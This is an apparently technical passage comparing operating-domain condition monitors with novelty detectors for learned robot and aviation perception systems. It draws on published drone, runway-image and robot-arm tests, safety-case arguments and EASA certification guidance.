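Restricting place and time also makes testing easier, because trials in one room on weekday mornings cover much of what the robot will meet there, while no number of trials covers every living room at every hour. But the trial conditions must match those in which the robot will work. If the installer ran the trial in December, the sun will be much higher at the same hour in June, and the robot may face glare that the trial didn't include. To reduce this mismatch, the monitor could require a new supervised trial every three months, which would also reveal gradual changes such as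 worn gripper pads.

Such limits make a home robot less useful. Many buyers want the toys picked up in the evening, while the children are brushing their teeth. A warehouse can accept these limits more easily because its layout changes slowly, the public stays out and the shifts are fixed.

Time limits exclude temporary events but do little against lasting changes. The vase may stand on the toy box for weeks, and a new rug with printed toys will still be there on Monday morning. If the cleaner polishes the floor on Tuesday afternoon, it will still be slippery for the robot at 10 on Wednesday.

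## What tests of both monitors on the same system have measured

The fairest way to compare a condition monitor with a novelty detector is to run both on the same system with the same inputs. Two aviation teams have done this, one with a drone over an airfield and the other with simulated images of runways. In both tests, the monitored network finds something in an image. That is only part of what a robot's policy does, so neither set of figures applies directly to the tidying robot.

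### A drone that looks for people

An air taxi must not land on a pad where someone is standing. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a six-rotor drone as a stand-in for the taxi. An onboard neural network marked each person it detected in images from a downward-facing camera.

The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, declared one domain for the drone and a narrower one for the network. The drone may fly at heights up to 100 m and speeds up to 15 m/s. The network's domain covers only heights between 20 and 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team based these limits on the available training data and its own judgment. At 80 m a person covers a quarter as many pixels as at 40 m, and high speed can blur the image.

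The condition monitor checks the limits on height, speed and camera angle with rules written in RTLola. Satellite navigation gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor subtracts the terrain height stored in a map to get the height above the ground. It also checks that the drone stays inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. The background is fairly uniform inside the fence, while there are trees, cars and houses outside it. Torens and colleagues use the fence partly to make unforeseen objects less likely.

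The novelty detector reduces each image to four numbers: average brightness, average color saturation, entropy and the share of pixels that lie on edges. Entropy measures how varied the gray values are and serves as a proxy for contrast. The team fits a distribution to each number over the training images, and the detector flags extreme values as unfamiliar. The detector can also combine the four numbers into a Mahalanobis distance. A software switch uses the network's output only if neither monitor has raised an alarm.

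In October 2022 the team made 12 flights with the same waypoints, using mannequins in place of people.

| Flights | Height | Speed | Camera | Inside the network's declared limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes, at the lower edge |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, tape on the lens | Yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No |
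| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45 degrees | No |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No |

The researchers picked 587 of the 6,993 recorded images at random and marked the 684 mannequins in them by hand. Precision, the share of the network's detections that were correct, was 0.74. Recall, the share of mannequins that the network detected, was 0.51. When the researchers dropped every image taken outside the limits, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

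That large improvement suggests that the team put the limits in sensible places. But half of the flights broke the limits on purpose, some by a wide margin. A drone in ordinary use would seldom do this, so the monitor would improve recall less. If only 2% of people appeared in images taken outside the limits, and the network missed all of them, dropping those images would raise recall only from 0.85 to 0.87.

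Recall also rises because the filter removes difficult images from the count, but the network doesn't detect anyone it missed before. It still misses a mannequin below the drone at 80 m, and in this design the pilot has to look for it with the help of the camera image and a warning light. The monitors weren't connected to the autopilot, so the flights didn't test a fallback. Torens and colleagues don't report what share of the images the filter removed, so it's unclear how often the detector would be unavailable.

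For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone stayed within every declared flight limit, so there was no violation for the condition monitor to detect. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on the other flights within the limits. Only the edge measure differed. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups completely.

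The researchers analyzed these images after the flight and gave no detection results for the taped lens alone. The test therefore shows that one of the four numbers changes under strong blur, but not how much the blur reduced the network's performance. A robot maker could copy the edge measure at little expense.

### Three measures of a monitor

Precision and recall on the remaining images can look excellent even if a monitor has thrown nearly everything away. In a separate paper on how to test monitors, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that count the rejected inputs as well. Dario and colleagues apply them to single images, where they become shares of all n images in a test:

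safety gain = (images with a wrong output that the monitor rejects) / n

residual hazard = (images with a wrong output that the monitor accepts) / n

availability cost = (images with a correct output that the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate of the network without a monitor. Suppose the tidying robot would drop 10 of 100 objects without a monitor. Its monitor stops it 12 times, and 6 of those stops prevent a drop. The safety gain is 6%, the residual hazard is 4% because 4 drops still happen, and the availability cost is 6% because the other 6 stops were unnecessary.

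This simple version treats all errors as equally dangerous and assumes that a false alarm leads only to lost work. The general version drops both assumptions and compares the hazards and the progress that would follow from each output, with and without the monitor, so a false alarm can also reduce safety. If the tidying robot stopped so abruptly that it dropped glasses it would otherwise have carried safely, its monitor could have a negative safety gain. Guerin and colleagues stress that the results hold only for one model in one operating domain, and that the same monitoring method may do better or worse elsewhere.

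### Three monitors on images of runways

Dario and colleagues' experiment used a network that finds the runway in an image taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each test image. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, marks something else, or draws a box that overlaps the true one by less than 70% (the shared area divided by the combined area). The network made errors in 20.2% of the test images.

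The declared domain requires that the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is within the landing approach of exactly one runway, nothing hides the runway, and the aircraft lands in clear daylight without fog or rain. The condition monitor checks only the approach condition, because the image collection has no weather data. It uses six numbers for the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be between about 150 m and 5.6 km from the runway and no more than 4 degrees to the side.

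The novelty detector uses the same four image properties as the drone study and rejects an image if any of them is extreme. A third monitor uses numbers from the network's last layer. During training, the team collected these numbers for correct detections, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of values in each group. The monitor raises an alarm when a new detection's numbers fall outside all the recorded ranges. It is also a novelty detector, but it is called the "feature monitor" to distinguish it from the one that uses image properties.

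The last two columns of the table follow from the three measures. The share rejected is the sum of safety gain and availability cost, and the final column is safety gain divided by that sum.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Condition monitor | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 22.4% |
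| Novelty detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Feature monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 37.7% |
| Condition monitor and novelty detector | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| Condition monitor and feature monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 26.7% |
| Novelty detector and feature monitor | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 23.8% |

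With all three monitors, the system rejects almost half of the network's errors. It also rejects images that the network handled correctly, and these rejections amount to 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Comparison with random rejection

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20.2% of the images it rejected would be errors, the same as the network's overall error rate. Dario and colleagues don't make this comparison, but they report the figures needed for it.

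The condition monitor rejects about 453 of the 2,212 images and catches about 102 errors. Rejecting 453 images at random would catch about 92. The novelty detector catches 91 errors, compared with 85 for random rejection. Chance could easily produce either difference. The feature monitor rejects only about 234 images but catches 88 errors, compared with 47 for random rejection, and this difference is far too large to be explained by chance.

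Dario and colleagues note that the safety gain from combining monitors is close to the sum of their individual gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But two monitors that rejected images at random would produce nearly the same result. If one rejected 20.5% of images and the other independently rejected 19.1%, their combined safety gain would be about 7.2%, compared with 7.4% for the condition monitor and the novelty detector. The two actual monitors do reject mostly different images, but that doesn't show that they detect different kinds of error.

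The condition monitor did poorly on the runway network, but in the drone flights, dropping the images outside the limits nearly eliminated false detections. The difference probably depends on how much performance changes outside the limits. A drone at 80 m, or with its camera tilted by 45 degrees, takes very different images from one within its limits. The runway network, however, made errors in 19.6% of the images taken inside the approach limits and 22.4% of those taken outside them, so leaving the limits barely changed its error rate. Likewise, a limit of 150 lux would do little to separate the tidying robot's good attempts from its bad ones if the robot worked equally well at 120 lux.

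The test also limited the condition monitor, which checked only one of the four declared conditions. But the monitor had the advantage of the aircraft's exact position from the simulator, whereas a real sensor would add errors.

The novelty detector used only four simple image properties, none of which measures whether the runway is easy to recognize. Its result is therefore weak evidence about detectors that use a policy's own features. It also rejected 19.1% of ordinary images, more than its design would suggest. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example of a cut-off. If they cut off the most extreme 1% at both ends of each property, the detector should reject at most about 8% of images that resemble the training data. The new runways probably look somewhat different from the old ones, or the fitted distributions don't match the data well.

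Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, included a random monitor in a test on road photographs. They declared a domain for an object-detection network, kept the 87% of test images that fell inside it, and trained several classifiers to predict the network's errors from the weather, road type, time of day, and image properties such as brightness and contrast. Two of the classifiers, a decision tree and a simple probabilistic classifier, did no better than the random monitor.

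Salvi and colleagues' proposed classifier, which uses readable fuzzy rules, rejected only about 3% of the images, and the monitored system had got slightly more than half of those wrong. The classifier caught none of the errors that could have led to a crash with a stopped car, which occurred in about 0.5% of the images. The comparison between monitors is rough, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sum varies from 40% to 47% in the published figures. Still, the results suggest that within a system's declared domain, knowing the weather or the time of day may not help much to predict which individual images it will get wrong.

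### Damaged images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the runway images in five ways, at three levels each, and left the position data unchanged, so the condition monitor could not react. The table gives some of the results as shares of the images in each row.

| Damage | Images with errors | Novelty detector rejects | Errors it misses | Feature monitor rejects | Errors it misses |
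|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 81.0% | 4.3% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 12.6% | 19.2% |
| Defocus blur, mild | 24.6% | 34.0% | 17.3% | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 100% | 0% | 21.0% | 32.7% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 17.0% | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
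| Gaussian noise, severe | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |

The novelty detector rejected 99.8% of the images with mild Gaussian noise, a fine random grain, although the network still handled 68% of them correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this rate acceptable because such damage is rare. That reasoning may hold for an aircraft with a pilot, but a home robot whose cheap camera produced similar grain every evening would stop working each time.

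Medium frosted blur, by contrast, nearly doubled the network's errors, but the novelty detector rejected hardly more images than it did without damage. Evidently the four image properties stayed within their usual ranges. The taped lens was an easier case, and a greasy fingerprint could resemble either kind of blur. A robot maker that relies on such a detector to catch smears should test it with real smears of several strengths.

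The novelty detector is also no better than chance at picking out the errors within most of these groups. Among images with mild defocus blur, for instance, 21.5% of those it rejects are errors, compared with 24.6% of the whole group. It is useful only for separating badly damaged images from ordinary ones. If 50 of 1,000 images have severe noise, the detector rejects all 50, of which 41 are errors, and 181 of the 950 ordinary images, of which 39 are errors. About 35% of its rejections are then errors, compared with the 23% expected from rejecting images at random.

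The feature monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, did badly on noise. With severe noise, it rejected 13.2% of the images, while the network made errors in 81.6% of them. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the features of each detection. When noise hides the runway completely, the network may detect nothing, so the monitor has nothing to examine. A similar monitor for the tidying robot could miss a toy that the robot fails to detect.

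The experiment also puts the condition monitor at a disadvantage. Fog is outside the declared domain, so a complete condition monitor with a visibility sensor could have raised an alarm. But a lens defect or a noisy camera violates none of the four declared conditions unless it hides the runway.

### The missing test on a robot

No published test appears to have measured both a monitor of declared operating conditions and a novelty detector on the same ground robot or robot arm. The 2026 survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* still describes monitoring complex robots against precise written specifications as a goal for future research.

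Some teams have tested only one of the two monitors. *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024) describes a monitor that compares a small ground robot's speed with the expected speed and corrects it on difficult terrain. *Demo Abstract* (2022) presents a novelty detector that runs in real time on a mobile robot.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, put two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot, but neither checks declared conditions. One compares what one network detects from camera images with what another detects from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It stopped the car in front of a box with a picture of a car on it, because the camera network detected a truck and the lidar network detected no vehicle. The same kind of check might keep the tidying robot from grasping at flat pictures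 of toys. The other monitor, a novelty detector, stopped the car for a person lying on the road, a posture absent from the training data. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately, in one scene, and report no error rates.

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) monitors a learned robot policy with a novelty detector and a network that predicts failures. The two together worked better than either alone. The novelty detector flagged unfamiliar situations before they led to failure, while the failure predictor caught small deviations at critical moments, such as a slightly wrong grasp.

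In the closest comparison on robot arms, *OLED*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested written rules and novelty detectors on the same recordings of robots at work. A language model writes the rules for each task, and a vision model checks them during the run. For example, a robot carrying an object violates one rule if the object falls before a proper release. These rules are explicit, like declared limits, but they describe how a task should go rather than the conditions in which the robot may work.

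The table gives balanced accuracy, the measure used for FAIL-Detect, on which guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Simulated arm | Two-armed ALOHA robot | WidowX arm | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules (OLED) | 83.0% | 71.0% | 69.7% | 54.1% |
| Random network distillation | 55.3% | 47.5% | 49.9% | 48.1% |
| logpZO | 61.5% | 38.5% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Similarity to known runs | 75.5% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 48.9% |

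On the three real robots, the novelty detectors did no better than guessing. The test was harder for them than their usual use because Sun and colleagues replaced the policy's features with those of a general-purpose image network and calibrated all methods on tasks that weren't in the test. A new task looks unfamiliar even when it goes well. With the policy's π0.5 features and familiar tasks, Park and colleagues measured 78% for the Mahalanobis distance on a real arm in a kitchen and 68% with cubes. The written rules also made errors, raising false alarms in 60% of successful runs on the Franka arm.

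The number of trials needed probably explains part of the gap in the evidence. Suppose the tidying robot fails in 10% of its trials and a monitor raises an alarm in 20% of all trials. If 15% of the trials with an alarm end in failure, the monitor is somewhat better than random. A team would need about 250 trials with an alarm, or 1,250 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Both monitors could run during the same trials, but the robot would have to carry on after every alarm to show whether the alarm was right.

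## What each monitor can support in a safety case

No published test compares the two monitors on one robot, so the tidying robot's manufacturer can't cite one to show that the robot is safe enough for a stranger's living room. The manufacturer has to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Either monitor can be part of this case, but the two support different claims and need different evidence.

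### How a safety case is built

Engineers start with a claim about the whole system, such as "the arm does not injure anyone in the room", and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. Hodge and colleagues explain that if the system has learned components, the team works out how each one could contribute to a hazard and sets safety requirements for it. For instance, the people detector might have to find a child within 0.3 seconds.

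Every claim applies in a context, here one model of robot with one software version in a private home. It also depends on assumptions the manufacturer accepts without proof, for example that the owner hasn't fitted another company's gripper. The evidence consists of test records, calculations, proofs and inspection reports. A reviewer looks for objections that could defeat a claim even if all the evidence is correct. The manufacturer can answer an objection with more evidence or narrow the claim.

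A runtime monitor can turn an assumption into a claim. If the robot has no light sensor, the manufacturer has to assume that the room has at least 150 lux, and only the owner can keep that true. With a sensor, the manufacturer can claim that the robot stops in darker rooms, and must support this with evidence about the sensor, the software and the brakes. Hodge and colleagues want a system to log violations of its safety requirements during use, because these would invalidate the safety case. The manufacturer therefore has to maintain the case for as long as customers use the robot. It can start from the argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's defence research laboratory, which include one for a safety monitor in a system with a learned component.

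### An argument from declared conditions

If the manufacturer claims that the robot acts only in the conditions for which the company validated it, a condition monitor can support this claim in four steps.

| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The validation trials covered the declared domain. | Trial records sorted by light, floor type and number of adults |
| When a condition fails, a sensor or classifier registers the change. | Calibration records for the light sensor, and measured detection rates for wet floors, children and pets |
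| The monitor raises an alarm before the deadline. | Code review, tests at each limit, and timing measurements on the robot's own computer |
| After an alarm, the robot reaches a safe state. | Trials of the fallback outside the domain, for example in a dark room with a glass in the gripper |

The trials probably take the most work. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that European aviation guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of a learned component's operating domain. This is difficult even for the tidying robot, whose short list of five bands of light, three floor types and zero to three adults gives 60 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 1% of runs, the team needs 299 runs without a failure. Doing this for every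 combination would take 17,940 runs.

The team could instead do five runs in each combination, 300 in all, and claim a failure rate below 1% for the domain as a whole. But if the robot fails one time in five in one combination, the five runs there have a 33% chance of showing no failure.

The main objection is that the trials shared conditions nobody wrote down. For example, none of the trial rooms had a rug printed with toys, so the claim is false in a room that has one, even if all six declared conditions hold. The monitor shows only that the declared conditions hold whenever the robot acts. To support the original claim, the manufacturer must also argue that its list of conditions is complete. Hazard analysis, single-factor tests and customer reports make that more plausible but can't prove it.

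### An argument from resemblance

A novelty detector would support a different claim, that the test results still apply because the current inputs resemble the test data.

| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| In test runs that the detector accepted as familiar, the robot rarely failed. | Number of failures among accepted runs, with a confidence limit |
| The detector accepts an input only if it resembles the test data in every respect that affects the outcome. | Trials with many staged changes, including subtle ones, and a count of failures that the detector accepted |
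| The robot meets the various familiar situations about as often as it did in the tests. | Records from customers' homes, compared with the test records over weeks |
| After an alarm, the robot reaches a safe state. | Trials of the fallback in unfamiliar scenes |

The most serious objection is to the claim about "every respect that affects the outcome". The detector would probably miss the polished floor and the vase on the toy box. The team can stage such changes one at a time, but it can't show that it has thought of them all. If it could, it would add them to the declared domain and wouldn't need the detector.

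Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can also miss a change in how often familiar situations occur. Suppose 5% of the accepted test runs involve glasses, which the robot drops 10% of the time, while it drops other objects 0.5% of the time. Its overall failure rate is just under 1%. In a home where 40% of the runs involve glasses, the rate is 4.3%. Every glass there resembles a glass in the test data, so the detector raises no alarm. The manufacturer has to compare large numbers of inputs with the test data, rather than single inputs, to notice the difference.

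The claim also rests on test data, whereas a novelty detector uses training data. The manufacturer can close this gap by fitting the detector to the test runs, or by showing that both sets of data cover the same situations. This is harder if the manufacturer bought its policy from another company and never received the training data. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning tells applicants who buy a finished model to take the supplier's documented operating conditions into account when they define their own domain. A robot maker could write a condition monitor from such a document. It would have to make its own recordings for a novelty detector, and an alarm would then mean only that an input is unlike those recordings.

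### Why a condition monitor fits more easily

Each check in a condition monitor corresponds to a named assumption. If a reviewer asks why the robot stops at a reading of 165 lux, the manufacturer can answer from the safety case that the trials went down to 150 lux and the sensor may read 10% too high. If the reviewer asks why the novelty detector stops the robot at a score of 22.5, the answer may be that this was the 95th of 99 calibration scores. That explains the rate of false alarms but doesn't connect the threshold to any hazard.

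When an alarm goes off in a customer's home, "light below 150 lux" shows which part of the safety argument no longer holds, unlike "score above 22.5".

The rules are also ordinary software, a few lines of code that a reviewer can inspect in full. A tester can feed in readings of 164, 165, 1,350 and 1,351 lux, then a reading that never changes, and check whether the monitor reacts correctly. The rules stay the same when the developers retrain the policy, although the trials that justify the limits have to be repeated. A detector that uses the policy's internal features has to be refitted and recalibrated after each retraining.

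Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters, which are part of the learned model, and wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. A filter is efficient, but its performance depends closely on the model. This dependence is a weakness in a safety case, because a single defect in the model could cause the robot to make an error and the filter to fail to detect it.

### How much of the advantage remains

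The tidying robot measures light with a simple sensor and uses learned classifiers for the other five conditions. The rule C = 0 is trivial to verify but the value of C is not, so each classifier needs its own part of the safety case, with its own training data, operating domain and measured error rate.

A condition monitor still has the advantage that its errors are easier to measure. A picture either shows a child or doesn't, and a person can usually tell which, so the team can label 10,000 pictures and count the classifier's errors. The team has no comparable way to label a picture as "different from the training data in a way that matters", because that depends on what the robot would have done next.

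A safety case needs evidence for simple sensors too. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "inlier" for data that fall inside the declared domain because of a data-handling mistake, such as a wrong unit. If the light sensor reported foot-candles and the monitor treated them as lux, a glaring 3,000-lux room would register as 279 lux and pass. A test with a bright lamp and a calibrated meter would reveal this mistake, but feeding numbers into the code would not.

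A declaration can be too narrow or incomplete, and the first mistake is easier to find. Kaakai and colleagues describe a component for takeoff with a declared limit of 0.4 times the speed of sound, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft or they missed a requirement. With a monitor in place, alarms on cargo flights would soon prompt people to ask which is true. A condition missing from the declaration sets off no alarms, so the manufacturer may learn of it only from an accident.

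Even a complete list of conditions wouldn't make the policy correct, since the white mug falls even in a room that satisfies every limit. The safety case therefore also needs a claim about how often the robot fails inside its domain and how much harm those failures cause.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance try to include this uncertainty in the argument. In their example, a self-parking car must not collide with pedestrians while moving. They use the declared conditions, the risk analysis, and uncertainties about the data, the model and the testing to build a Bayesian network, which updates probabilities as new observations arrive. During a drive, the network uses the measured conditions to estimate how well the obstacle detector will perform and how uncertain that estimate is. A similar network for a tidying robot could assign less confidence to its detector in a room at 155 lux with three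 adults than in an empty one at 500 lux. But the network includes only conditions that somebody put into it, so a printed rug would not change its estimate.

### The case against accuracy scores

Papers on novelty detectors usually report how well the detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, for example with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* that performance scores of this general kind are not enough to establish a safety claim.

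Expected calibration error compares a network's stated confidence with how often it is right. A network that reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a perfect score, but a robot that relies on it and drops three glasses in ten isn't safe. A safety case needs evidence that the error rate on the inputs the detector accepts is below a stated limit.

Cheng and colleagues express the task of the detector as two conditions on sets. Let S be the set of inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, D the declared domain, and K the set of inputs on which the network is certain of its answer. Then the detector must satisfy

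S ⊆ D and S ⊆ K

which means that every accepted input lies inside the declared domain and is one on which the network is certain. The network must also be right often enough when it is certain. If all this holds, the error rate on accepted inputs stays below the limit. A team can test the two conditions separately.

Under S ⊆ D, a novelty detector makes an error if it accepts the living room at 120 lux, even though the training data include evenings this dim and the robot tidies normally. Cheng and colleagues give a similar example of a car whose domain is Munich. A standard detector probably can't distinguish Munich streets from those in other German cities, so they recommend defining the domain by things visible in an image, such as weather or features of pedestrians. This restriction seems unnecessarily strict for a robot that also has a condition monitor, since a position sensor can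 check a location limit without the image.

Hodge and colleagues have other objections to accuracy scores. They found that some researchers use a detector's accuracy to judge how safely it will work, as if "unfamiliar" meant "unsafe". They add that even a system that is right 99% of the time may not be safe. A detector that judges one image per second with that accuracy makes 36 mistakes an hour, and you can't tell from the accuracy whether any of them matters. A mistake could be accepting an unfamiliar towel, which is harmless, or an unfamiliar knife, which may not be.

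Scores also depend heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers chose, because new objects that look much like familiar ones are harder to detect than strange colors. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection methods for classifiers, in which unreliable training labels clearly reduced overall performance in ways that were hard to predict. For a robot, the corresponding mistake might be to calibrate the detector on runs wrongly recorded as successful.

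### Replies to the critique

The most direct reply is to test the claim that the safety case needs. Cheng and colleagues propose hypothesis testing, as in medical trials. If the claim is that the tidying robot fails in fewer than 1% of the runs its detector accepts, then 299 accepted runs without a failure support it with 95% confidence. If one of the accepted runs fails, the team needs 473 accepted runs. If the detector accepts 80% of runs, the team needs about 374 runs in total to get 299 accepted ones. That number is large but feasible for a manufacturer.

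The result applies only to homes like those in the sample. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data from cars in ordinary use for a long period, such as a year, including situations outside the declared domain. A company could first sell the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature and add automated driving later. A robot maker could similarly start with a version that works only under supervision. The paper outlines a method but doesn't test it. One open problem is how to determine whether a network is certain without relying on its own confidence, which may be inflated. Cheng and colleagues suggest changing the input slightly many times and checking whether the answer stays the same. For a robot policy, the team would have to compare planned movements and decide how much they may differ.

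Another reply is to build monitors that detect dangerous performance rather than novelty. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) describe a process for creating such monitors using degraded data. The monitors are meant to recognize when a model's performance has become a safety risk, even though the correct answers aren't available during use. This addresses the objection that unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. The approach presumably works best for changes that engineers can imitate in data, such as blur, and less well for those that are harder to imitate, such as a slippery floor.

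Detection rates can also become useful evidence once the manufacturer ties them to a hazard. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a detector by numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Suppose the robot's arm would hit someone in 1 of 100,000 runs without a monitor, and the manufacturer accepts 1 in 200,000. The monitor then has to prevent half of those accidents. If the fallback works in 90% of cases, the detector must recognize at least 56% of the dangerous situations in time. The safety case should include a measured detection rate for this hazard. This rate is difficult to measure because accidents would occur in only 1 of 100,000 runs, so the team has to stage them with dummies.

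Novelty detectors are easier to justify as development tools. The team can run one over the planned trial scenes to find parts of the declared domain that the training data hardly cover, such as carpets in bright sunlight. Hodge and colleagues report that safety engineers currently respond to such gaps by refining the requirements or shrinking the declared domain. The safety case then relies on the additional data or the narrower domain, so the detector doesn't have to work perfectly in a customer's home.

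### Guidance from York and the SMIRK safety case

The best-known guidance on safety cases for learned components is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It provides patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. AMLAS covers one learned component at a time, from its safety requirements through data, training and verification to its integration in the system. The tidying robot's manufacturer could use it once for the policy and again for each classifier in the condition monitor.

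The data stage affects both monitors. Hodge and colleagues say that data should be complete, relevant, accurate and balanced with respect to the declared domain. "Relevant" means that the training data contain nothing from outside the domain, so the recordings at 120 lux would have to be removed. A novelty detector fitted to the remaining data would be more likely to raise an alarm in the dim room, as S ⊆ D requires. But the policy might perform worse in dim light, which would matter whenever the light monitor reacted late.

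SACE, a companion guide that the York group published in 2022, covers the whole autonomous system in its environment. One of its stages concerns what the system does after it leaves its intended operating context. Evidence about the tidying robot's fallback belongs mainly in this stage, because a dark room affects the wheels, the arm and the people nearby as well as the policy. Hodge and colleagues write that most research on OOD detection examines how unfamiliar data affects the learned component and neglects how the effect spreads through the rest of the system.

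Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS in a complete, openly published safety case for SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. They deliberately kept its declared domain small and added an OOD detector based on reconstruction error. SMIRK shows that a full safety case can include a novelty detector alongside a declared domain, but it isn't evidence that a regulator would accept the argument for a product. Images from a simulator are also far more controlled than images from a living room.

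A novelty alarm is not automatically safe. It could cause an accident by making a car ignore an oddly dressed pedestrian, or a rear-end collision by making the car brake. The manufacturer of the tidying robot has an easier choice, because stopping the arm is usually safe, but it still has to argue that stopping is safe for each task, including those where the arm is holding a glass.

### What aviation regulators ask for

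In its guidance for aircraft, the European regulator EASA asks for both kinds of monitoring. Under objective EXP-05, applicants should design a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay inside the declared domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Other objectives cover monitoring the component's outputs and confidence, and recording the results. Torens and Gupta (2025) similarly summarize the certification guidance as mandatory supervision of the environmental conditions and a check that these match the training distribution.

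A condition monitor checks the range. The word "distribution" is less clear. It could refer only to the declared parameters, in which case a monitor would compare how often the light is below 200 lux in use and in the training data. This would detect a home where the robot always works at dusk, but not a printed rug. "Distribution" could also refer to the images, which would require a novelty detector. The difference may not matter much in practice, because another objective, which Torens and colleagues quote, lists domain monitoring and detecting OOD input data as separate requirements.

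EASA also expects developers to use recorded data to assess safety throughout a system's service life. One of its examples is a check for drift, a gradual shift in the distribution of inputs away from the original assumptions. A check like this could detect the home with many glasses.

If too much risk remains, EASA asks for an additional layer of protection. Torens and colleagues explain that this can mean switching off the learned component's output and handing over to a recovery system, and that the protective measures should be independent of one another. They warn that the system might seldom be available if the component had to stay off after a single alarm. Their drone has a pilot who takes over. A home robot usually has no one trained to do so, so its maker needs stronger evidence that the automatic fallback works.

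None of this was binding by September 2026. The objectives come from the second issue of the concept paper, which EASA published as guidance in March 2024. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as the first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to bring the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and invited comments until August 12. EASA (2026) still called that issue "proposed" in a status paper for a September conference.

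The industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still listed ED-324 as under development.

Robot makers don't have to follow these aviation documents, but they can adopt the idea of monitoring both range and distribution. The approval process is harder to copy. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant that wants to use an approved function at another airport should review the boundaries of the declared domain and the data behind them. A manufacturer that sells 10,000 tidying robots can't repeat such a review for every living room. It has to declare a domain that covers its customers' homes in general, or install the robot in each home with a short trial.

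### The limits of the machinery

Machine safety has an older counterpart to the operating domain, called the "limits of the machinery". Designers begin by determining these limits when they assess a machine's risks under ISO 12100, the basic international standard for such assessments. The limits cover use, space and time, as well as other factors such as the environment and the materials the machine handles.

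Most of the tidying robot's conditions fit this scheme. The permitted objects and people are limits on use, the room and the reach of the arm are limits on space, and light and wetness belong to the environment. The manufacturer's declaration left out a limit on time, the service life of the gripper pads. A robot maker can therefore start its declared domain from a document its safety engineers need anyway. But the standard's categories don't include the range of a policy's training data, so the engineers have to add limits that come from the data, such as the camera's position and exposure settings.

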